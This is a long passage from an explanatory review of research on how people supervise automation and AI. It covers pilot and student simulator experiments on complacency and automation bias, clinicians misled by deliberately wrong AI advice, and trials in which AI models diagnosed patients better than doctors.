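An experiment could distinguish inattention from a sensible decision to limit checking. Researchers would need a task with a calculable best rate of checking, and an eye tracker to record how often people looked. They would then increase only the penalty for missing a failure. People who were limiting their checks sensibly would look more often, at close to the new best rate, and would usually notice a failure when they looked at it. Inattentive people would keep checking too little despite knowing about the higher penalty, or would look straight at a failed gauge without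 noticing.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task. This strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was, but people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently. That is hard to explain as a sensible adjustment to reliability. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas one would expect complacency to worsen as the automation's good record grew.

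Other findings are also mixed. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, as expected if they adjust their checking to the risk. But they still detected fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that mind wandering did not depend on the automation's reliability, which suggests a limit on attention. However, a person whose mind wanders may still check the display as often as necessary.

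In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI systems said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Yet one participant described being "snapped" out of inattention when an AI cited an article that did not exist. People cannot report lapses they never noticed, so interviews probably make checking look more deliberate than it is. Reduced checking is most likely a deliberate choice in some cases and a lapse of attention in others, sometimes for the same person.

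### When a more reliable machine is harder to supervise

As failures become rarer, a supervisor gets less practice at spotting them and has less reason to expect them. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators tend to underestimate the possibility of error in systems that fail once in 10 million hours. If operators work 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, fewer than one in a hundred will see such a failure.

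The remaining failures may also be harder to recognise, because developers can most easily fix the ones people notice. A poor translation program produces obvious gibberish, but a better one may produce a fluent sentence that leaves out the word "not", and a reader who does not know the original language has no reason to doubt it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

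*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends her argument to AI agents, whose users may have to review large amounts of complicated output. It also claims that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities needed to oversee it.

Whether the whole system becomes safer depends on how much the supervisor's performance declines as the machine improves. The following figures are invented to show the possible outcomes.

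| Machine's error rate | Share the supervisor catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 5% | 40% | 3% |
| 2% | 0% | 2% |

In the first two rows, the machine makes 60% fewer errors, but the supervisor misses five times as large a share of them, so twice as many errors get through. In the last two rows, the supervisor stops catching anything, but the system still becomes safer because the supervisor had caught so little before. Improving a machine is therefore most likely to make the system less safe where human checking has been working well.

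*Making Automation Work*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an "automation paradox": as systems grow more complex, accidents become less likely but are often more severe. Halving the number of accidents still increases total deaths if each accident kills three times as many people.

A supervisor may also do more than catch errors. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises engineers who treat variation in human performance only as a liability, and argues that few of their usual solutions would work without that variation. For example, a nurse may delay a drug because the patient looks unwell, before any alarm has gone off. A hospital that counted only the machine errors its staff caught would miss this, and might underestimate the risk of removing the nurse.

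Commercial flying became safer while pilots still supervised the automation. An article in Communications of the ACM gives rates of 1.4 crashes per million departures in 1989 and 0.2 fatal accidents per million in 2008, though crashes and fatal accidents are not quite the same measure. The article attributes the improvement to an industry that studied how equipment, software, procedures and people work together, so automation alone does not explain it.

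## Laboratory experiments with pilots and other operators

Psychologists can test these theories by giving volunteers a machine that fails at times the experimenters choose. The experimenters then know exactly how many failures there were to find, which nobody knows for a working cockpit. In a typical experiment, a volunteer steers a simulated aircraft with a joystick while an automated system monitors the gauges.

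### Missing what the machine misses

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 volunteers steer and manage fuel on a desktop flight simulator over four 30-minute sessions. An automated system monitored for malfunctions, and the volunteers had to catch any it missed. The system detected a constant 56% or 88% of malfunctions for some volunteers, and alternated between the two rates every ten minutes for others.

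After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with constant automation caught about a third of the malfunctions that the system missed, while those with alternating automation caught about 82%. The alternating system missed 28% of malfunctions on average, and the better of the constant systems missed only 12.5%. But if people caught a third of the better constant system's misses, about 8% of all malfunctions went undetected by both the system and the person, compared with about 5% for the alternating system. The alternating system may therefore have been safer when a person was monitoring it, even though it missed more malfunctions on its own.

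People whose only task was to watch for malfunctions detected them very efficiently, and changes in the automation's reliability did not affect how well they did so. This supports the view that complacency comes from competition between tasks. It fits less well with Young and Stanton's proposal that idle operators have less attention to give, although half an hour may be too short for that effect to appear.

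Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, whereas Parasuraman and his colleagues compared different kinds of automation. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do.

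There were 100 events over the eight flights. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake but that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (Skitka gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65% in her discussion, but the average she reports implies 59%.) The unaided students caught nearly all of the events, so difficulty cannot explain why the aided students missed so many.

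The published abstract says that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only for the 12 events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided students gave an average of 88.7 correct responses and the others 83.7. The aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. They would have done worse overall if mistakes on those 12 events had mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as mistakes on the rest.

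The aided students steered no better than the unaided students and found the work just as hard, even though the aid could have left them more attention for steering. On average, they underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate, or who said it let them hand over responsibility, made more errors of both kinds. Those who estimated that it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. It is hard to tell whether they made fewer errors because they distrusted the aid, since students who check the gauges also discover more of its mistakes.

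Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe the cause of such errors and lead managers to choose the wrong remedy, such as more training. When an aid announces 94% of events, checking the gauges while it is silent rarely reveals one. Some students may therefore have checked less for the sensible reason described earlier, without having any special faith in computers.

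In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew either alone or in pairs, with an aid that again failed to announce six events. On average they missed 1.85 of the six, or 31%, and the pairs did not miss significantly fewer than the students flying alone. If two people each missed 31% independently, a pair would miss only about 10%. However, the experimenters had also given the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to do.

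### Following wrong advice

The students in the 80-person experiment did even worse when the aid gave wrong instructions. On average they followed 3.92 of the six (65%), although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested 25 pilots who flew airliners with computerised displays. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the automation sometimes failed to carry out an instruction, such as a change of altitude, and the pilots missed about 55% of these faults. The simulator also displayed a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire.

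Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Obeying a doubtful fire warning can be the safer mistake, because an airliner can normally fly with one engine shut down, whereas an engine fire may destroy the aircraft. But the pilots did not defend their decision that way, and if they had followed their own stated rule, they would have left the engine running. Mosier and her colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An investigator who relied on such a pilot's account might conclude that the pilot had checked the other indicators and found them consistent with a fire.

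Telling some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Both experiments exposed people to repeated failures, so after the first one they had reason to be suspicious. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues looked only at the first failure after a run of good performance. Volunteers diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant with an aid that was always right at first, then without warning gave either no advice or wrong advice. People who got no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. When an aid's diagnosis is uncertain, designers would thus do better to have it give no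 advice than a guess, provided users can tell that it has stopped advising.

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot they had just seen fail. The robot led each volunteer to a meeting room, and for half of them it went into the wrong room on the way. A few minutes later, the experimenters filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot then pointed away from the marked exit the volunteers had come in through. All 26 followed it, including those who had seen it get lost. In small additional tests, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

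All 26 people followed the robot, but by the rule of three, as many as about one person in nine might not. A greater difficulty is that the volunteers were taking part in a robot study in a university building, and may have assumed that the researchers would not let them come to harm. They may also have thought that a robot built for emergencies could lead them to a better exit even if it had got lost on the way to a meeting, since that is a different task.

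Studies of the question in other settings have given mixed results. Robinette, Howard and Wagner reported in 2017 that when people had to escape from a virtual maze, a robot's poor performance cut their stated trust in it by 53%, and people who trusted it less were also less likely to use it again. An independent experiment by Salem and colleagues in 2015 gave a result closer to that of the smoke-filled corridor experiment. Its 40 participants rated a faulty home robot as less trustworthy but were not noticeably less willing to do what it asked, including some odd requests. Neither study repeated the evacuation, so the most striking result from the corridor experiment still comes from 26 people in one building.

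### How reliable does an aid have to be?

If people follow bad advice and stop looking for themselves, a poor enough aid will leave them worse off than no aid. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined the results of 20 studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be to help. They fitted a line relating an aid's reliability to its effect on performance, which crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of about 70%. Performance depended more on the aid's reliability when people were busy.

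Designers should treat this as a rough average. Imagine someone who is right in a share *h* of cases when working alone and who simply adopts the aid's answer in a share *k* of cases, chosen at random. If the aid is right in a share *r* of cases, the person's accuracy becomes

*kr* + (1 − *k*)*h*,

which is higher than *h* only if *r* is higher than *h*. In this simple model, the threshold is the person's own accuracy. An aid that is right 80% of the time would help a trainee who is right 65% of the time and harm an expert who is right 95% of the time. A threshold of 70% across 20 studies may therefore reveal as much about how hard the laboratory tasks were as about the aids.

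The threshold also depends on how people use the aid. A bad aid would do no harm beyond distraction to someone who could ignore it completely. Someone who knew exactly when to consult an aid could benefit from one that was right 60% of the time.

A single reliability percentage is least informative when the problem an aid is meant to detect is rare. If one suitcase in 1,000 contains a weapon, an aid that never gives a warning is right 99.9% of the time, well above the 70% threshold, but it misses every weapon.

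*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined 18 experiments to examine how much of a task a machine should take over. As the machine did more, people performed better in routine operation and, less consistently, had a lighter workload. But they knew less about what was going on and performed worse when the machine failed. The harm seemed most likely when the machine chose the action as well as analysing information. A display that tells a pilot to turn left would therefore be riskier than one that only shows where other aircraft are.

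Skitka's students had shown the same trade-off within one experiment: the aid helped them on the events it handled correctly and harmed them on the rest. The trade-off may be weaker among experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for it in realistic simulations with experienced nuclear plant operators and did not find it. Such operators have years of training in how the plant works, unlike students who learned the task that morning. Onnasch and her colleagues summarised their experiments mainly by whether effects were statistically significant, so their analysis is better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size.

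### Ignoring a machine that is right

In all the experiments described so far, people relied on the machine too much. Other experiments have led people to rely on it too little, most easily through false alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be real.

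If 25% of alarms are real and a person responds to a random 25% of them, that person ignores three-quarters of the real ones. Responding to every alarm would be better if ignoring a real one does more than four times as much harm as responding to an alarm, and ignoring every alarm would be better if it does less than four times as much. The habit of matching the response rate to the percentage of real alarms is therefore never better than both alternatives.

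Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, had student pilots perform a steering task while a display warned them of possible conflicts with other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with fewer alerts, but their steering improved. They may have steered better because they were ignoring the alerts, which would be dangerous. Or they may have learned that a system that warns of even unlikely conflicts rarely misses a real one, and so spent less time watching the traffic themselves.

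Lowering an alarm's threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses, so designers often have to choose between these errors. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms did more damage. They made people less willing both to act on an alarm and to rely on its silence, whereas misses appeared to reduce only reliance on its silence. But *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (2018) found no general difference between the effects of the two errors in a simulated baggage-screening task. People working with an aid prone to misses responded faster when a target was present, but neither speed nor accuracy showed that false alarms were worse overall. The case for preferring misses is therefore weak, especially where a miss can kill someone.

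People can also stop using a machine that gives no alarms. *Algorithm Aversion*, published by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015, reported five experiments on forecasting. In some of them, participants used application details to predict how well business students would do, then chose whether to stake a bonus for accuracy on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. The model was more accurate than the people, but it almost never predicted a student's exact class rank, so anyone who watched it saw it make mistakes. Participants who had watched it were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

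People in these experiments forgave a human's mistakes more readily than a model's. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants had mostly not seen the algorithm fail, so the two findings are compatible.

The same difference may help to reconcile algorithm aversion with automation bias. Dietvorst and his colleagues showed people how far off each forecast had been, while a student who missed a red gauge that the monitor failed to announce may never have found out. People might therefore reject a good forecasting model because they see its small errors, and rely on a worse monitor because they never discover its errors. Robinette's volunteers don't fit this explanation, because they saw the robot make a mistake and still followed the robot.

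*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* measured how much people lose by neglecting good advice. Participants decided whether a signal was present, with help from an aid that gave its own answer and a confidence level. The aid's *d′*, a measure of how well it could tell signals from background noise, was 3. This means that it would be right about 93% of the time if signals were present half the time and it favoured neither answer. Participants used its advice so inefficiently that their performance was close to that of the worst strategies the researchers had modelled. Pairs of people combined their judgements far better than a person and the aid did.

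An invented example shows how large such a loss can be. A person who is right 69% of the time alone uses an aid that is right 93% of the time. They could reach 93% by always copying the aid, and slightly more by combining its evidence with their own. If they tossed a coin to decide whose answer to use, they would reach only 81%, and advice to "stay sceptical of the machine" would make their results worse.

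### What the laboratory leaves out

Machines fail far more often in these experiments than in real use. Skitka's aid made 12 mistakes in about 67 minutes, or one every five and a half minutes. Even the better of Parasuraman's constant systems missed a malfunction about every five minutes. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes the information on modern cockpit displays as close to 100% valid when the relevant indicators agree. Experimenters need frequent failures because, at real-world rates, a volunteer would probably finish the session without seeing one.

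Frequent failures probably make people more watchful, so the experiments may understate how often a working operator would miss a rare one. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested this more directly by giving each volunteer only one failure in a session. When the task was complicated, fewer volunteers noticed the failure if it came late in the session. Such experiments need many volunteers because each can be surprised only once.

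Other features of the laboratory probably make people perform worse than they would at work. Skitka's students took part for course credit and had two five-minute practice flights. Nobody could die if they missed a red gauge, and they had no colleagues or passengers to answer to. The airline pilots in the engine-fire experiment had far more skill, but they too knew that the engine was simulated. Mosier and her colleagues found that accountability instructions had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence about what a real threat of death or dismissal would do.

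Contrary evidence is also easier to find in a laboratory. Skitka's students had four gauges and a map on one screen, and they knew all of them were accurate. Mosier notes that a modern cockpit has layers of information that change with the display mode and the stage of flight, so a pilot may have to search for the contrary indicator. A short experiment with a simple screen cannot show how much harder this makes checking, or whether years of experience make up for it.

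Students missed 41% of unannounced faults, but that does not mean airline pilots would miss the same share. The comparisons between students with and without the aid are more trustworthy than the percentages, because researchers assigned the aid at random and both groups faced the same six events. To estimate how often working professionals follow a machine that is wrong, researchers have to test them on the decisions they make every day.

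## Experiments in which clinicians received wrong AI advice

In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists follow wrong AI advice. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, which rate how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

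*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

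Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, so only the very experienced radiologists did better than that, and only just.

Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate of 30% was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists can be misled but not how often this happens in routine screening. As in the experiments with students and pilots, such conditions could make people more or less careful than they are at work. The figures also compare only right advice with wrong advice, so they do not show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

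A smaller experiment by Taib and colleagues (2026), which Sánchez also reviews, did compare readings with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both ways while a camera tracked their eyes. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with AI prompts. The cancers were the same both times, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop. However, Taib's team deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate.

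Some of the effect of wrong AI advice on clinicians may have little to do with AI. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. According to Sánchez, the wrong advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. A hospital that warned its doctors only about AI would leave them just as vulnerable to wrong advice from colleagues.

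### Physicians trained to question an AI's answers

Teaching doctors how AI systems go wrong is an obvious safeguard. In a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers left the suggestions unaltered for a randomly chosen half of the physicians and inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases for the rest. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the suggestions. Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had seen scored the answers on the diagnoses considered,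 the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives average scores of 84.9% with unaltered suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

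These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the main score by about 28 points per flawed case. If the errors also had no effect on the 30% of physicians who did not consult ChatGPT, the drop was about 40 points among those who did.

According to the registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the scoring scheme was designed to detect uncritical acceptance of wrong information, so it may have detected more harm than an ordinary test of diagnosis would. But the scheme cannot explain the whole effect, because the physicians also chose the wrong diagnosis more often.

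The trial had no group without AI, which makes the harm harder to interpret. If the physicians would have scored 80% on their own, the flawed suggestions lowered their scores by about seven points and the unaltered ones raised them by about five. If they would have scored 74%, almost the whole gap between the groups came from the benefit of good advice.

The trial also had no group of untrained physicians. As Sánchez observes, it therefore shows that the 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect in these physicians, but it does not show that training is useless. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points too, or they might have lost 30, which would mean the course cut the loss by about half. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, and then randomly assign the physicians within each group to receive right or wrong advice.

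### Wrong advice that experience does not correct

In *Doctors vs. algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments to test whether physicians discover an AI's mistake once they see how their patients fare. The AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug that had the same effect on all patients. The drug was moderately effective in the first experiment and completely ineffective in the second.

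Most physicians in the first experiment gave more doses to the patients classified as highly sensitive and judged the drug more effective in them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that this did not depend on whether physicians liked AI or thought the system reliable, although the researchers had expected it to. In the second experiment, the physicians did not realise that the drug did nothing, even though, as Viñas told Digital Health Insights, patients recovered exactly as often without it.

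She attributes this partly to a *causal illusion*, the belief that one event causes another when it does not. An invented example shows how a wrong classification can contribute to this illusion. Suppose 70% of patients recover with or without a drug, and a doctor gives it to 90 of 100 patients wrongly labelled "sensitive" to it and to 50 of 100 others. The doctor then sees 63 treated patients recover in the first group and 35 in the second. The recovery rate is 70% in both groups, but a doctor who remembers successes and does not compare rates will conclude that the drug works better in "sensitive" patients. The doctor also has little to compare with, because only ten patients in the "sensitive" group went untreated.

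The last section suggested that people may keep relying on a bad monitor because they never discover its errors. The physicians in this experiment saw the evidence and still learned little from it. According to Digital Health Insights, they did no better than the lay people in an earlier experiment by the same researchers. But medical knowledge was of limited use in a task that mainly required comparing recovery rates. In practice, doctors mostly learn whether a drug works from controlled trials rather than from their own patients, which protects them from this error where such trials exist.

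### Low trust does not always mean rejection

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, had 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and reported how much they trusted it. They gained ten points for a right decision and lost ten for a wrong one, and they learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct.

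The clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. Yet before they learned the answer, they rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower for trust on a seven-point scale.

The participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Their decisions were right 66% of the time, whereas rejecting every recommendation would have been right 52% of the time. But a small drop in trust may not be enough to make someone reject a recommendation. At the first wrong recommendation, which followed four correct ones, average trust fell to about 3.5 out of seven, and 28 of the 68 participants still accepted. Those 28 may have had no doubts, since the average could have fallen because other participants became suspicious. Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether the people who doubted a recommendation were the ones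 who accepted it.

The study was a pilot with several weaknesses. A company recruited the participants from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their professional licences. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, though excluding them raises the acceptance rate for wrong advice only to 52%. Most participants were nurses, who do not usually make such diagnoses alone, and some may have accepted a recommendation because they could not think of a better answer.

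Specialists working in their own field can rely little on AI advice. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to classify images with AI advice. The dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement, and they relied more on the AI's correct advice than on its incorrect advice. Such doctors are hard to mislead, but they also gain little from a good AI. Whether their caution was sensible depends on whether they were more accurate than the AI.

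### Who resists wrong advice

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Two of them found that experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice, and one found the same for more self-confident people. Dratsch's radiologists fit the pattern, although his study had too few participants to be included in the review.

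Clinicians who resist wrong advice may resist all advice. Of the ten studies in the review that examined how expertise affected clinicians' decisions, five found that experts agreed with the AI less often, and the other five found no clear relationship. Self-confidence has the same drawback, since a doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis will also reject the AI's right one. Resistance helps only if the clinician rejects more of the wrong advice than of the right advice. In an exploratory analysis, Choudhury and colleagues found signs of this selectivity among participants who had more than ten years of experience or were more self-confident, as both groups showed a wider gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations.

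Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme contrast between trainees and fully trained clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. They gave 21 clinicians four real children's records each and provided AI support for two of them. When the AI was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right two-thirds of the time. But the published percentages imply that the two groups together made only about ten decisions with wrong advice, so a few different answers would have greatly changed the result.

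Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinics, and 12 used a simulated AI. Experts may have less time to question advice in a busy clinic than in a laboratory, so expertise may protect less against wrong advice at work than it did in these experiments.

### How often can the AI be wrong before it does harm?

An aid that sometimes misleads doctors may still be worth having if it is right often enough. Working out how often requires knowing how the same people perform on the same cases without advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) provides such figures for 259 physicians and medical students in Sweden.

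The participants looked at 21 photographs of eardrums, for 30 seconds each, and decided whether each ear was healthy, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. Doctors who mistake fluid for an acute infection may prescribe unnecessary antibiotics. Participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, this time with probabilities that seemed to come from an AI. One of the researchers had made up these probabilities, which pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and the wrong one for three.

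Clinicians' overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with AI advice. It rose from 67% to 83% when the advice was right, but fell from 41% to 25% when the advice was wrong.

Let *G* be the gain in accuracy when the AI is right, *L* the loss when it is wrong, and *e* the share of cases in which it is wrong. The net effect is

(1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*,

which is zero when *e* = *G*/(*G* + *L*). In the Swedish experiment *G* and *L* were both 16 points, so the break-even error rate is 50%. An AI that was wrong in 5% of cases would add about 14 points to accuracy, and one that was wrong in 30% would add about six.

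That makes even a mediocre AI look useful, but the calculation weights all mistakes equally. If a mistake does *w* times as much harm when the AI is wrong as when it is right, the break-even error rate is *G*/(*G* + *wL*), which falls to 9% when *w* is 10. At the experiment's error rate of one in seven, the AI would do more harm than good if *w* were above six.

The formula also applies to critical cases alone. With the Swedish figures, an AI that was wrong in 5% of all cases but 70% of critical ones would raise accuracy by about 14 percentage points overall but lower it by about six points in critical cases.

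Hedman and colleagues also published a count of individual decisions that does not quite match their percentages. By that count, accuracy with right advice was 78%, not 83%. The gain would then be about 11 points and the loss about 17, which would lower the break-even error rate to 39% and the critical value of *w* to about four.

Both results are only a rough guide. People who notice that an AI is often wrong will probably rely on it less, which reduces both the gain and the loss. The three photographs with wrong advice were also harder than the rest, and participants might resist wrong advice better on easier ones. Everyone saw the photographs first without advice and then with it, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice.

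In the same experiment, experience protected doctors only partly. Participants had started with the right diagnosis on 322 of the occasions when the AI was wrong, and they abandoned it on 174 of them. The most experienced physicians gave up right diagnoses less readily than the least experienced ones, but they had more right diagnoses to lose. Their accuracy on the three photographs fell by 20 points, from 56% to 36%, more than in any other group. Medical students' accuracy fell by 18 points, from 35% to 17%.

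### Is a doctor with an AI better than either alone?

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from many fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Hospitals usually hope for a better result, in which a doctor and an AI correct each other's mistakes and so do better together than either would alone.

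When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together tended to do better than people alone, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. One likely reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. The losses appeared in decision tasks, such as diagnosis, while combinations did better at creating things, such as text.

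The Swedish experiment fits this pattern, because the made-up AI was more accurate than the participants.

| | 18 photographs, AI right | 3 photographs, AI wrong | All 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 67% | 41% | 64% |
| Participants with the AI | 83% | 25% | 75% |
| The AI alone | 100% | 0% | 86% |

The AI alone has the best average, but the participants alone do best on the three photographs that the AI gets wrong. The best option depends on how much worse a mistake on those three is than a mistake on the others. If it is less than about four times as bad, copying the AI does the least harm. If it is between four and six times as bad, the combination does the least harm, and if it is more than six times as bad, the participants working alone do.

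Even that narrow range disappears if one uses Hedman's count of decisions instead of the percentages. Copying the AI would then be best up to a ratio of nearly five and working alone best above it, so the combination would never be best. This is one experiment with an invented AI, and better ways of combining doctors and AI might work where simply showing the advice did not. But a compromise between a doctor and a machine can retain too many of the machine's errors to be safe in critical cases and too many of the doctor's to be accurate in ordinary ones.

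Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI that is usually right. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use the language model GPT-4. According to Sánchez's account, the model alone scored 92%, while the physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial did not establish why physicians using the model scored so far below the model alone. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed right answers that contradicted their first impressions.

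## Studies in which AI diagnosed patients better than doctors

In Goh's trial, GPT-4 working alone scored far higher than the doctors who could consult it. Researchers have since compared newer AI systems with doctors, sometimes on the records of real patients, and the AI has often diagnosed better. The strongest evidence comes from two papers published in *Science* in 2026. The first tested an AI on emergency patients in Boston, and the second tested a Microsoft system that works through a case step by step.

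### Emergency patients in Boston

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley et al., 2026) compared OpenAI's language model o1 with two experienced internists (specialists in adult medicine), using the records of 76 emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The model and the internists read the same records and listed up to five possible diagnoses for each patient at three stages: triage, when a nurse judges how urgently the patient needs a doctor; after an emergency doctor had examined the patient; and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

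Two other internists graded the lists without knowing who had written them. To hide the source, the researchers put every list into the same format and spelled out the abbreviations. This worked well, as one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The table gives the share of patients for whom a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
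|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 did best at every stage. It led the better physician by nine patients at triage, eight after the examination and two at admission, and Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two stages. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the AI "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

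With only 76 patients, the figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for o1's score at triage runs from about 56% to 77%. Two physicians are also too few to represent the profession. After the examination stage, their scores differed by seven patients, which was almost as large as o1's lead over the better physician. A third physician might therefore have matched o1 or fallen far behind it.

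The same researchers tested o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, on written cases. In 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors who used their ordinary reference sources in an earlier study. On the six cases from Goh's trial, it scored 97% and the doctors scored 74%, although with so few cases a gap of that size could be due to chance.

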